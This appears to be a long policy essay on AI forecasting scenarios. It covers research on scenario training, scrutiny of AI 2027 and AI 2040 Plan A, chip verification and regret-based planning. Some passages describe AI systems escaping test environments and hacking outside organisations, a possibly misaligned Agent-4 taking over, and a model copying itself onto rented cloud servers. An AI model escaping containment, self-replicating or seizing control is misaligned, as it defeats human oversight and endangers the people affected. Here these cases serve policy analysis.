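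Phadnis and colleagues tested people who plan for a living, including company heads, transport executives and government planners. They ran workshops at three American transport agencies, which wanted advice on roads, railways, ports and other freight infrastructure for the next 30 years. Each participant filled in a questionnaire a few days beforehand and then read one scenario, which the researchers assigned at random while keeping the mix of professions similar across groups. Each group spent the morning discussing its scenario and judging investments under it, then compared results with the other groups after lunch.

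At an ocean port, participants' average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% afterwards. Yet in 198 of their 285 judgements, participants changed either their recommendation or their confidence in it. At a state transport department, 189 of 343 judgements changed, again with no clear overall shift in confidence. Some judgements became firmer and others weaker, and these changes roughly cancelled out, so measuring only average confidence would have missed them.

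### Accuracy

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock divided experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory. The foxes generally made better forecasts, but not in his scenario exercises. In these exercises, which the economist Bryan Caplan summarises in *Mind Wide Open* (Bet On It), Tetlock asked experts to imagine many ways that Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop, and to give the probability of each outcome.

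Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts had considered increasingly specific possibilities, such as Quebec seceding and Alberta then moving closer to the United States, and each seemed more likely once they pictured it. They also raised their probabilities for things that did not happen, so their accuracy fell. Foxes who specialised in the country were affected most, because hedgehogs tended to dismiss strange possibilities without considering them.

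Breaking a vague possibility into specific ones is called unpacking, and it can improve a forecast. A planner who had never thought of a cyberattack on a data centre should raise her estimate of a disruption when someone mentions it. But she then has to lower her estimates of other outcomes to keep the total at 100%, and Tetlock's experts did not lower theirs enough. Dividing every probability by 1.58 would bring their total to 100% and reduce a 40% estimate to about 25%. It would not make the forecasts accurate, because the probabilities of the most vivid outcomes had probably been inflated more than the rest.

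The exercises are better evidence about whether people's probabilities add up correctly than about whether their forecasts are accurate. Canada stayed together, so anyone who had raised their estimate of a break-up scored worse. If Quebec had seceded, the same change would have improved their score. Two countries are too few to show whether imagining unusual futures usually makes forecasts worse, but the total of 158% would have been wrong whatever happened, because the probabilities should have added up to 100%.

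Goodwin and colleagues had a clearer measure of accuracy because they created the data themselves. They showed 68 business students graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets over 20 weeks. Demand varied at random around 125 units, so 125 was the best forecast every time. Some students saw only the graphs, and others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product.

Students without scenarios were off by 16.9 units on average, compared with 24.3 for students who read mild scenarios and 23.4 for those who read strongly worded ones. A commercial forecasting program using the same graphs was off by 10.7. The students who read scenarios seem to have believed whichever one matched the latest week and discounted the other. After a week of high demand, for example, the best case looked as if it was already happening. These students also made worse decisions about how much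 to manufacture. In every group, with or without scenarios, nearly all the students underestimated how much demand varied.

The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage, because no story about a phone could help anyone predict random numbers. A good scenario about AI contains real information, such as how long a data centre takes to build. But people planning for AI could easily make the same mistake. Someone who reads a fast and a slow scenario in the week of an impressive model release may think the release confirms the fast one, although a single release is often compatible with both.

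The largest test took place in the first year of the US intelligence forecasting tournament, which began in September 2011. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned about 1,600 people to scenario training, probability training or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, use decision trees, and avoid predicting too much change. Probability training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources, and watch for biases such as overconfidence.

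The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the result. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.62.

Both kinds of training improved accuracy in the first year, but probability training improved it more. Mellers and colleagues also report scores for different stages of the questions that stayed open for at least a month. Some participants worked alone, some could see other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams. Averaging the scores for these three groups gives:

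| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

In *Better forecasting*, Collins puts the improvement at around 10% for both kinds of training, in line with Tetlock's figure. In these averages, scenario training comes close to 10% only in the first week and makes almost no difference later. In the last week, team members with scenario training did slightly worse than those with none. Probability training kept most of its advantage throughout. The averages are rough, but the early benefit of scenario training would make sense if imagining different futures is most useful before much news has arrived.

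Even the early improvement may not have come from imagining futures. The scenario training also included a warning against giving a set of possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%, the mistake Tetlock's experts had made, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that warning from that of the scenarios. The team dropped scenario training after the first year and kept probability training. The results are good evidence for teaching probability when the goal is accurate short-term forecasts and the training lasts 45 minutes.

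### Flexible plans

The best evidence for scenarios concerns people's choices. At the third agency, a federal one, Phadnis and colleagues asked 27 experts how the government should invest in 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. For each type, the experts picked one of four strategies. The least flexible was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type.

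Before the workshop, the experts chose specific projects, the least flexible strategy, 65% of the time. After they had compared several scenarios, this fell to 50%. The share for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%, and the share for the most flexible rose from 7% to 11%, though this smaller change could more easily be due to chance. Specific projects remained the most popular choice, perhaps because many of the experts thought American infrastructure was in such poor condition that it needed work in any future.

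This workshop had no control group, so a day's discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The experts may also have guessed what answer the organisers hoped for, because the questionnaire identified the more flexible strategies and participants discussed which investments would be useful in most scenarios. The researchers also analysed 351 recommendations as if each were independent, although they came from only 27 people. The shift is large enough to take seriously, but one workshop can't establish its size.

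A more flexible plan also isn't always better, because a government that sets money aside for ports may pay more later or build nothing while it waits. Nobody will know for decades whether these experts' second choices were wiser than their first.

The morning sessions at the port were closer to reading a single story like *AI 2027*. After working with one scenario, participants tended to change their minds in the direction it suggested. Of the changed judgements about investments that were useful in the scenario, 63% became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. Of those about investments that were wasteful in the scenario, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% of all changed judgements. This is partly circular, because the participants' own votes decided which investments were useful or wasteful. It still suggests that people can start planning for a scenario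 after one morning with it, even when the organisers assigned it at random and nobody claimed it was likely.

People were less likely to revise judgements they were already certain about. At the port, participants revised 71% of their judgements after the first scenario, but only 37% of those they had been certain about. They might have resisted a scenario that contradicted them, or the scenario might have agreed with them and given them no reason to change.

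### From freight and floods to transformative technology

The conjunction fallacy probably carries over to scenarios about AI. Tversky and Kahneman found it in students and professional forecasters, in questions about people, sport, disasters and foreign policy. None of their explanations depends on the event being near or familiar. But their forecasting questions were only a sentence or two long. Readers may react differently to a story that takes hours to read, because the added detail gives them more to picture but also more chances to notice a weak step.

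The accuracy results carry over much less well. Questions in the tournament stayed open for 102 days on average, and the forecasters could update their answers as news came in. Somebody deciding in 2026 what to do about superintelligence in the 2030s has few similar events to count, so they can't use one of the main techniques that probability training teaches. But the tournament can't show whether scenarios work better over ten years, and Tetlock's exercises give some reason to doubt that they do.

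Distance in time is less of a problem for the results about confidence, because Kuhn and Sniezek's students forecast 50 years ahead and the freight planners had to think 30 years ahead. Both experiments give reason to doubt that scenarios make people humbler about the distant future. The accuracy of the students' forecasts won't be fully known until 2046.

The freight planners are more like the people who will make decisions about AI than students are, but they had decades of experience with roads and ports, while many politicians and executives are new to AI. If people with less settled opinions change their minds more, as they did at the port, a single scenario could influence these newcomers more than it influenced the planners. An organisation that wants to use one story should therefore ask its staff to record their recommendations before they read it. It should also give some of them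 a different story, so that it can see which recommendations depend on the story people read.

Most of these experiments tested people who read scenarios or spent a few hours in a workshop, so they provide little evidence about what people learn from writing a scenario. People who received scenario training in the tournament were asked to imagine futures themselves, but they had only 45 minutes of instruction, which is very different from spending months writing a scenario.

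The organisers of AI tabletop exercises could collect better evidence with little extra work. Some already survey players before and after a game. They could randomly choose half of the next group to take both surveys before playing, and compare their answers with those of people who played between the two surveys. Both surveys could ask for the probability of an event whose outcome will be known within a year, how confident people are in that probability, and which of several plans they would choose. A year later, the organisers could score the probabilities and check whether the players who had become more confident had also become more accurate.

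## Testing a policy inside a scenario

A scenario can help show whether a proposal would work, as well as forecast events. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project challenges anyone with a policy for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which governments adopt it and the world is better off as a result. The group expects many proposals to fail this test. Unlike a set of exploratory scenarios, scenario scrutiny tests a single plan for weaknesses.

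The writer puts the policy into the story on the date it would take effect and keeps asking what happens next. At each step the writer also checks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever serves it best, given its limits and what the others are doing. If a company in the story could escape a new law by moving its data centres abroad, the writer has to let it move or explain why it stays. Governments and companies sometimes act against their own interests through ignorance or poor coordination, and the group accepts this as long as the writer gives the reason. A commenter on the post thought the rule fails for leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls the commenter attributed to ego and whim. A writer can allow for this by making the president short-tempered, as long as he also loses his temper when that would hurt the policy.

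### Weak points in a proposal

Some proposals turn out to have almost no content. The group's example is a call for the democratic, multinational development of AGI. Anyone writing this into a scenario would have to specify which countries take part, how they vote and who controls the computers, and the person who proposed it may not have thought about any of this.

A bad analogy can also hide a policy's weakness. Government retraining seems sensible because workers who lost their jobs to machines in the past moved into new kinds of work. In a scenario where AI can do all office work, office workers might move into manual jobs, or into jobs where customers want a human being. The writer has to ask whether there are enough of these jobs, and how soon automated researchers will build robots that can do the manual ones.

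People who call for the United States to "beat China to AGI" rarely say what it would do next. *Scenario Scrutiny* quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what would follow if the United States won by a year. It could hack the Chinese projects, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence, or enjoy fast economic growth until China catches up.

Treaties in scenarios tend to rest on optimistic assumptions. A writer may forget that countries that were racing before they signed will probably look for a way out afterwards. Critics can find such assumptions by asking what would happen if, for example, the head of the leading company secretly wanted to be a dictator, or AGI took longer than expected and China had time to build its own chip industry.

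A plan can also contradict itself or leave the main problem untouched. The group's examples are a pause that nobody could verify and a liability law.

### A liability law in *AI 2027*

Strict liability would make an AI developer pay for harm its system causes even if nobody can prove it was careless. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Suppose Congress passes such a law in 2026 and the rest of *AI 2027* happens as written.

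In 2027, OpenBrain uses a system called Agent-4 internally to make its AI research 50 times faster. The staff can't tell whether Agent-4 is aligned. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but shutting it down would drastically slow OpenBrain's research and give DeepCent the lead.

By this point in the story, the law probably does little to change OpenBrain's choice. Agent-4 has not yet injured anybody who could sue, and if it eventually takes over, there will be no court to hear the case and no company to pay damages. A smaller disaster could lead to large damages, but executives who think they are months from superintelligence may accept that risk. DeepCent has little reason to fear American courts. The group accepts that the law might have prevented some risky public releases earlier in the story.

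A supporter of liability could reply that this is the wrong scenario. If the main danger is criminals misusing a public model, courts and companies survive the harm, and the threat of damages works. The group considers this a fair reply, because the two sides can then argue about which future is more likely. It criticizes people who expect a race and misaligned AI but still recommend liability.

The supporter could also say that liability is only one part of a larger package. For small measures like this, the group suggests looking for a version of the future in which the measure matters, then asking how likely that version is and how much the writer had to change the original story to reach it.

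Events have made that version easier to write. By the summer of 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and hacked outside organisations, as the host of a Lawfare podcast reminded Kokotajlo that August. Those organisations still exist and could sue. If a writer adds a few such incidents before Agent-4 appears, OpenBrain pays for the damage, its insurers demand better containment, and Agent-4 starts out in a more secure data centre. OpenBrain still has to choose between continuing and falling behind, so liability is not a complete plan, but it works better as a partial measure than the group's example suggests.

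### The pause that needed earlier work

While drafting *AI 2040*, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. It then had to work out what each government would do after signing.

Each side would gain by continuing in secret while the other waited, and each would know the other was tempted to do the same. Neither could safely stop without a way to check what the other's data centres were doing. Inspectors can count chips, but they also need to know whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. Much of the technology for checking this did not exist. The group revised an earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop it, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification". It also changed its own policy priorities.

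How early the programme must start depends on how long the devices take to develop. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, puts this at one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes combines special-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have checked and that can analyse sensitive information without revealing it. If the devices take three years and a president wants to sign a treaty in 2029, work has to begin in 2026, before anyone knows who that president will be.

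According to the same report, detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons would face severe political obstacles. So a writer who extended the pause to military drones would need another way to enforce it.

The history of arms control already showed that a treaty needs verification. The story also showed that the verification work had to come before the treaty, and that a government could pay for it without waiting for one. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and the devices would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

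### How an author can rig the test

The group compares scenario scrutiny to asking builders for a blueprint, a budget and structural calculations before awarding a contract. A client can reject builders who can't supply them, but one who can may still be the wrong choice. Similarly, a policy that works in one plausible story may cost too much, fail in most other futures, or do less good than an alternative.

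An author who chooses the scenario can also make almost any policy pass the test. A supporter of retraining can assume that robotics stalls for thirty years, and a supporter of liability can assume that every disaster is small enough for the courts to survive. As thezvi acknowledges in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the group's own plan requires alignment to be so hard that a race would probably end badly, but easy enough to solve before the treaty collapses. All of these conditions are possible, but each makes a pass weaker evidence for the policy. Authors should list such conditions and estimate how likely each one is. Letting an opponent of the policy choose the scenario would be better still.

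Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he hopes policymakers will go further and play war games in which somebody's job is to break the plan. He gave the example of a war game the Japanese navy played before the Battle of Midway, in which the officer playing the Americans kept his fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans did not know the Japanese were coming. The Americans did know, and they won the battle in much the same way.

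*Scenario Scrutiny* lists four drawbacks of the method: readers get stuck on details, busy officials would rather have a page of principles, writers grow more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped, and writers become too attached to one future. It describes the last as perhaps the biggest risk. It recommends footnotes and supplements, a short list of the main ideas, outside reviewers, and policies that would also work in other futures. It claims that writing a scenario still reduces confusion more than abstract argument does, but cites no experiment comparing the two.

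### What *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes

*AI 2040* is the group's attempt to test its own recommendations this way. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives by default in 2030 because that is the median date of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo expects it sooner.

In the story, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that leaves the race much as it was. AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates argue over five plans. Kokotajlo described them to Lawfare from fastest to slowest, apart from Plan A, which comes between B and S:

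| Plan | What the American government does |
|---|---|
| D | Lets companies race to superintelligence |
| C | Slows down by a few months, but tries to stay ahead of China |
| B | Also holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Makes a deal with China to develop AI slowly and openly |
| S | Shuts down the development of more advanced AI |

Whoever wins the election is supposed to choose Plan A. Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains that the two governments in the deal can control where new advanced AI chips go because only a few companies can design or make them. Inspectors trace existing chips by checking customer records and looking for large data centres. The group estimates that they would find 98.5% of these chips, which then go to data centres that the other country can audit.

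Some of these data centres only serve customers, and slow connections between their chips make them inefficient for training models. Research and training happen elsewhere, and the companies have to publish "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look* (2026). This lets outsiders check whether training is safe and whether a company has given its AI a secret loyalty. It also helps other companies and countries catch up, so that no single company or government controls the most capable systems.

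In the scenario, China and the United States gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts. AIs at that level work on alignment under heavy guard until the world is ready for superintelligence in 2040. Life still changes quickly in the meantime. Governments cap economic growth at one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, while the rest live well on a "citizen's dividend".

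### The odds, and the value of the detail

According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Lawfare's host said that Kokotajlo had recently raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18%, and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A. Using his 18% estimate, the chance that they adopt it and avoid catastrophe is 0.18 × 0.85, or about 15%.

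Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right thing to people who probably won't listen. This is reasonable if carrying out only part of the plan would also do some good. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the plan, thinks it would, because strong verification and transparency would help even without the rest.

*total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal, an old and simple idea. The details help explain why the deal should last about ten years and not fifty. Alexander notes that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026 and that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. The group calculates that if China hid 1.5% of its chips, China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so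 dangerous AI will eventually need so little hardware that inspectors can't find it. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* rejects Plan S mainly because of the risks of collapse and secret projects. If inspectors missed far more than 1.5% of the chips, Plan A would have less time too.

Writing out the dates also showed that almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret this, because the American government would find it easier to get China to join if it had already regulated its own companies. Rodriguez and Cox also report that Chinese companies make much of their progress by building on American work, so slowing American companies first would slow Chinese ones too.

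### Whether superintelligence is coming

Many critics reject the plan because they don't expect superintelligence soon, or doubt that it would be so powerful. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the whole scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to start. Scenario scrutiny can't settle this disagreement, because a plan to delay superintelligence could work at every step and still be a serious mistake if superintelligence was never close. thezvi, who believes it probably is close, agrees with the critics that the plan would be a mistake if it weren't.

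Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says he doesn't know which side is right. He suggests that both sides agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more willing to slow down. thezvi likes this in theory but asks who would make and keep such an agreement, since people have rushed past earlier red lines almost without noticing.

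### Whether both governments would sign

Alexander says that America is wise in the story "by narrative fiat", while its rivals still have to behave believably. The group therefore exempted the most important government from its own equilibrium test. The group is open about this, and anyone who recommends a plan has to assume that somebody follows it. But the story can then show only what would happen if the US government chose the plan, and gives little evidence about whether it would.

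China has to behave believably in the scenario, and Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this makes the American problem worse. Plan A attracts Beijing by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better verification would not resolve this conflict, because it doesn't decide who should be ahead.

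The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would feel the need for a deal. It estimates that American AI models are about eight months ahead, but China leads in robots, batteries, electricity and much else, and its leaders may not believe that a small gap in AI could ruin them. Kokotajlo concedes that this would undermine his argument about China's motives, but replies that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

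His reply shows that one side or the other would usually have a motive, but a treaty needs both to have one at the same time. Fear of losing control of AI could give both sides a motive, since the danger doesn't depend on who is ahead. The plan therefore relies on both governments coming to share that fear.

### Disputes after signing

*Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements. In the story, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators think it is dangerous and Chinese regulators don't. The US president phones Xi Jinping, they shout and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic notes that international agreements usually exist to replace this kind of bargaining, and that governments would want to know the rules before giving a rival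 the power to destroy their data centres.

Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks even shouting would be better than the present situation if both sides could see each other's research. That may be true, but the group's own question is "what happens next?", and in the story the answer is a phone call that happens to go well.

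### What happens if the deal collapses

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the deal holds back software improvements while the world keeps building chips. There would be about 100 times as much computing power by 2033, and 100 times as much again by 2040. If the deal then broke down, an intelligence explosion could happen much faster than if nobody had signed it.

The size of this effect depends on how much extra computing power speeds up research. Forethought takes from the group's work an estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Kokotajlo guessed on Lawfare that it would be about three times. An explosion that would have taken a year without the extra chips would then take:

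| Deal collapses in | At 5× faster for every 10× in computing power | At 3× faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 15 days | About 41 days |
| 2040 | About 14 hours | About 4.5 days |

Even on Kokotajlo's figures, governments would have very little time to react. He proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". Builders would fit the new data centres with switches that let either country destroy them. Destroying them would return the world to roughly the number of chips it had before the deal. In case somebody tampers with the switches, China could put its data centres in Canada and the United States could put its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them.

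The switches would remove chips but not what people had learned in the meantime, and Forethought warns that unused software advances would build up too. The plan's openness makes this harder to solve because everybody would have read the research. Building fewer chips and letting algorithms improve instead would create a different problem because, as a reader commenting under Forethought's post points out, software progress is harder to predict and regulate than hardware.

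The critic of the deal adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch. No comparable signal shows that a rival has started an intelligence explosion, so a government might destroy the data centres by mistake. It might also destroy them deliberately if its own economy depended on them less than its rival's did. This is a serious weakness in the plan, because the switches are meant for a crisis in which neither side trusts the other.

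### Privacy and power

Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent authoritarianism but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". *Is it Actually a Deal?* gives figures that support his concern. Under the plan, AI services that keep no record of what customers ask could use computing power equal to about 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, while services without that protection could use the equivalent of 100 billion. If people used AI for nearly everything, governments could then read most of what they do.

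This fits badly with Kokotajlo's assurance on Lawfare that customers' use of AI would be no more exposed than it is today. In his reply to the critique, he said that Plan A would still work with far more private use and without its ban on releasing powerful models openly. If so, the group should change the plan, since these restrictions reduce support for it and aren't needed. He also argued that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies would control AI and the public would see less of what they did. But the critic also worries that governments could adopt Plan A and later drop its privacy rules, and Kokotajlo agrees that they could.

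### Forecasts mixed with hopes

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the plan before publication, complains of "selective optimism". Readers can't easily tell which events the authors expect and which they only want. For example, the countries in the deal repeatedly make wise decisions about AI, and Ngo couldn't tell whether the group was predicting this or hoping for it. Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates the aspirations from the realistic parts. Few readers of a long story will open a supplement, so the group should have labeled the events in the story itself.

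## Turning scenarios into plans for mitigation and adaptation

Scenario scrutiny tests one policy in one story, but a government or company usually has many possible actions, several futures to consider and a limited budget. It can work out a plan in five steps: list its possible actions, score each one in each scenario, find the assumptions each one depends on, choose which actions to take, and agree in advance on the evidence that would make it change course.

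### Listing the actions

One way to make the list is to go through each scenario and ask what people in it would wish they had done a year or two earlier. The planner can sort the answers into mitigation and adaptation and write down the load-bearing assumption behind each:

| Action | Type | Load-bearing assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Develop devices that can verify a pause in AI training | Mitigation | Governments have a few years before they need the pause |
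| Halt the largest training runs | Mitigation | Rivals also stop, or are too far behind to take the lead |
| Test unreleased models for help with making pathogens | Mitigation | Companies give outsiders access early enough |
| Expand retraining for people who lose their jobs | Adaptation | Employers still need people for other work |
| Help hospitals and small firms secure their computers | Adaptation | Defenders can fix weaknesses about as fast as attackers find them |

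The last column can show that seemingly unrelated measures share a weakness. Verification devices and retraining programmes, for example, both take years to set up, so a government that relied on them would have little ready if AI advanced as fast as in *AI 2027*.

Some actions help in very different futures. In the ending of CFG's "Plateau" that leads to a wave of automated hacking, the developer of the open model urges everyone to upgrade their security, but few people do. The United States, the EU and China then ban the open publication of large models, but this mitigation comes too late because copies are already online. Better security would have helped in this story, and also in one where AI never stalls.

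*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, reviews expert surveys, prediction markets, computing models and scenarios to see how governments and others should use them. It recommends that governments hire technical experts, learn to evaluate AI systems, track trends and set up forums to coordinate with other countries, whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. These steps serve both mitigation and adaptation, because a government has to know what AI can do before it can restrict AI or prepare people for it. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised. The report endorses no particular forecast, and some of the views it brings together contradict one another.

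### Losses and regrets

Suppose a government is considering three plans. The first, emergency measures, would halt the largest training runs now and put the leading AI companies under guard. The second, waiting, would mean doing nothing new until the situation is clearer. The third, reversible preparation, would mean drafting emergency laws, building prototype verification devices, training inspectors, and agreeing on what would trigger further action.

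The government compares these plans in three scenarios. AI reaches superintelligence within a couple of years ("fast"), takes about fifteen years ("slow"), or stops improving much ("plateau"). Each scenario has to describe what would happen if the government did nothing. Otherwise a successful halt would turn the fast scenario into the slow one, and the government would no longer be comparing the plans against the same future.

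The losses below are invented, and higher numbers are worse:

| Plan | Fast | Slow | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Waiting | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Reversible preparation | 40 | 25 | 10 |

Emergency measures do worst in the plateau scenario, where they disrupt a useful industry to prevent something that would not have happened anyway. Preparation works best in the slow scenario because the government has time to finish it.

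A plan's regret in a scenario is its loss minus the loss of the best plan for that scenario. In the fast scenario the best plan loses 20, so a government that waited would have a regret of 100 − 20 = 80. Doing this for every entry gives:

| Plan | Fast | Slow | Plateau | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 0 | 25 | 60 | 60 |
| Waiting | 80 | 15 | 0 | 80 |
| Reversible preparation | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

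A planner who wants to minimize maximum regret chooses preparation. This action is robust because its results are acceptable in every scenario here, although it is the best choice in only one.

This rule needs no probabilities, which is useful when experts can't agree on them. But a government following it would choose preparation even if it were 99% sure of the fast scenario, though preparation would then have an expected loss of about 40, compared with about 20 for emergency measures.

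### When to plan for one case

A planner who is willing to use probabilities can compare expected losses. Let p be the chance of the fast scenario, and suppose the remaining probability splits 3:2 between slow and plateau. Outside the fast scenario, emergency measures then lose 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 60 = 54 on average. The same sum gives 24 for waiting and 19 for preparation. The expected losses are:

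- Emergency measures: 20p + 54(1 − p)
- Waiting: 100p + 24(1 − p)
- Reversible preparation: 40p + 19(1 − p)

Waiting is never the best plan here, because preparation loses less both in the fast scenario and on average outside it. Emergency measures beat preparation when 35(1 − p) is less than 20p, or when p exceeds 35/55, about 64%. A government more confident than this in the fast scenario should plan for it and accept the extra losses if it is wrong. The threshold doesn't depend heavily on the 3:2 split. It would be 56% if slow were the only alternative to fast, and 71% if plateau were.

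Planning for the plateau alone can also be right. If the plateau and the fast scenario are the only possibilities, waiting is the best plan as long as the fast scenario has less than about a 14% chance. That threshold assumes that waiting leads to a loss of 100 in the fast scenario. Someone who thinks an unprepared world might not survive superintelligence would set the loss much higher. If it were 10,000, waiting would be the best plan only if the fast scenario had less than about a 0.1% chance.

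Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against preparing early for AI. If AI arrives early and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe, whereas a government that prepares too early still ends up with experts and monitoring systems it can use. But badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can measure how much research is lost. Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, the argument for caution could justify almost any spending. A planner can guard against this by estimating the expense and drawbacks of each precaution as carefully as the harm from the disaster it is meant to prevent.

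Planning for one scenario is different from betting on it. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. A contingency plan for the fast scenario requires few resources until somebody uses it, so it can be worth writing even if the scenario's probability is far below 64%.

### Testing a plan across many futures

Organisations often decide which future is most likely and prepare for that one, an approach critics call "predict-then-act" planning. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) gives the example of Britain before COVID-19. The government was right to expect a pandemic, and influenza was at the top of its list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms.

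*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes two ways that planning from scenarios can fail. People may disagree about the forecast and be unable to agree on any plan, or they may agree on it too confidently and make a plan that fails when events turn out differently. Lists of risks can also leave out the ones that are hardest to predict. According to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, Britain's national security risk assessment excludes new risks more than two years away.

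Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed in the early 2000s, starts with plans instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer to test each plan in hundreds of plausible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions, or choose signposts that would show the conditions were approaching, and test it again. People who disagree about which future is likely can still use the results, because they can often agree on when a plan would fail.

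A planner can try a small version of this with the table of losses. Preparation's loss of 40 in the fast scenario assumes that much of the preparation is finished in time. If it isn't, the loss will be higher:

| Loss from preparation in the fast scenario | Maximum regret | Emergency measures have the lowest expected loss above |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 40 | 47% |
| 80 | 60 | 37% |
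| 100 | 80 | 30% |

If the loss exceeds 80, emergency measures also have the lower maximum regret. The plan's weak point is therefore preparation time. The government could do the quickest parts first, such as drafting the laws and deciding who may invoke them. That may improve the plan more than further debate about when superintelligence will arrive. A full analysis would vary every assumption at once, including the costs of a halt and the behaviour of rival countries.

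Comparing scenarios led American freight planners to choose more flexible plans, but robust decision making goes further by showing where a flexible plan would fail. The method still relies heavily on judgement. The computer can test only futures that somebody has described, nobody has a reliable model of how societies would respond to superintelligence, and somebody has to decide how bad a result is acceptable. A plan shouldn't depend on one forecast, as critics of prediction argue, but a government choosing between preparation and a halt still needs to know roughly whether p is 10% or 80%.

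### What a government needs in a crisis

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues apply this approach to emergencies caused by AI. They imagine, for example, that an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. The government would need to know who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down. It can answer these questions without estimating how likely the scenario is.

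Their library has 28 scenarios of four kinds: AI escaping human control, a few people using AI to gain power, biological attacks, and cyberattacks. Within each kind they varied three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each combination. They also listed 65 capabilities a government might need. For each one, raters ask whether it would help in a given scenario, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects from one to three.

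Governments with different priorities can use the same ratings to rank capabilities in different ways. A cautious government might favour capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely do harm, while another might consider only those that are essential in the worst scenarios. In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of these approaches. If that result holds up, a government could start with both before deciding how much risk to accept. But mobilising institutions was rated able to stop a crisis outright in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for restricting the use of a dangerous model, the highest of any capability.

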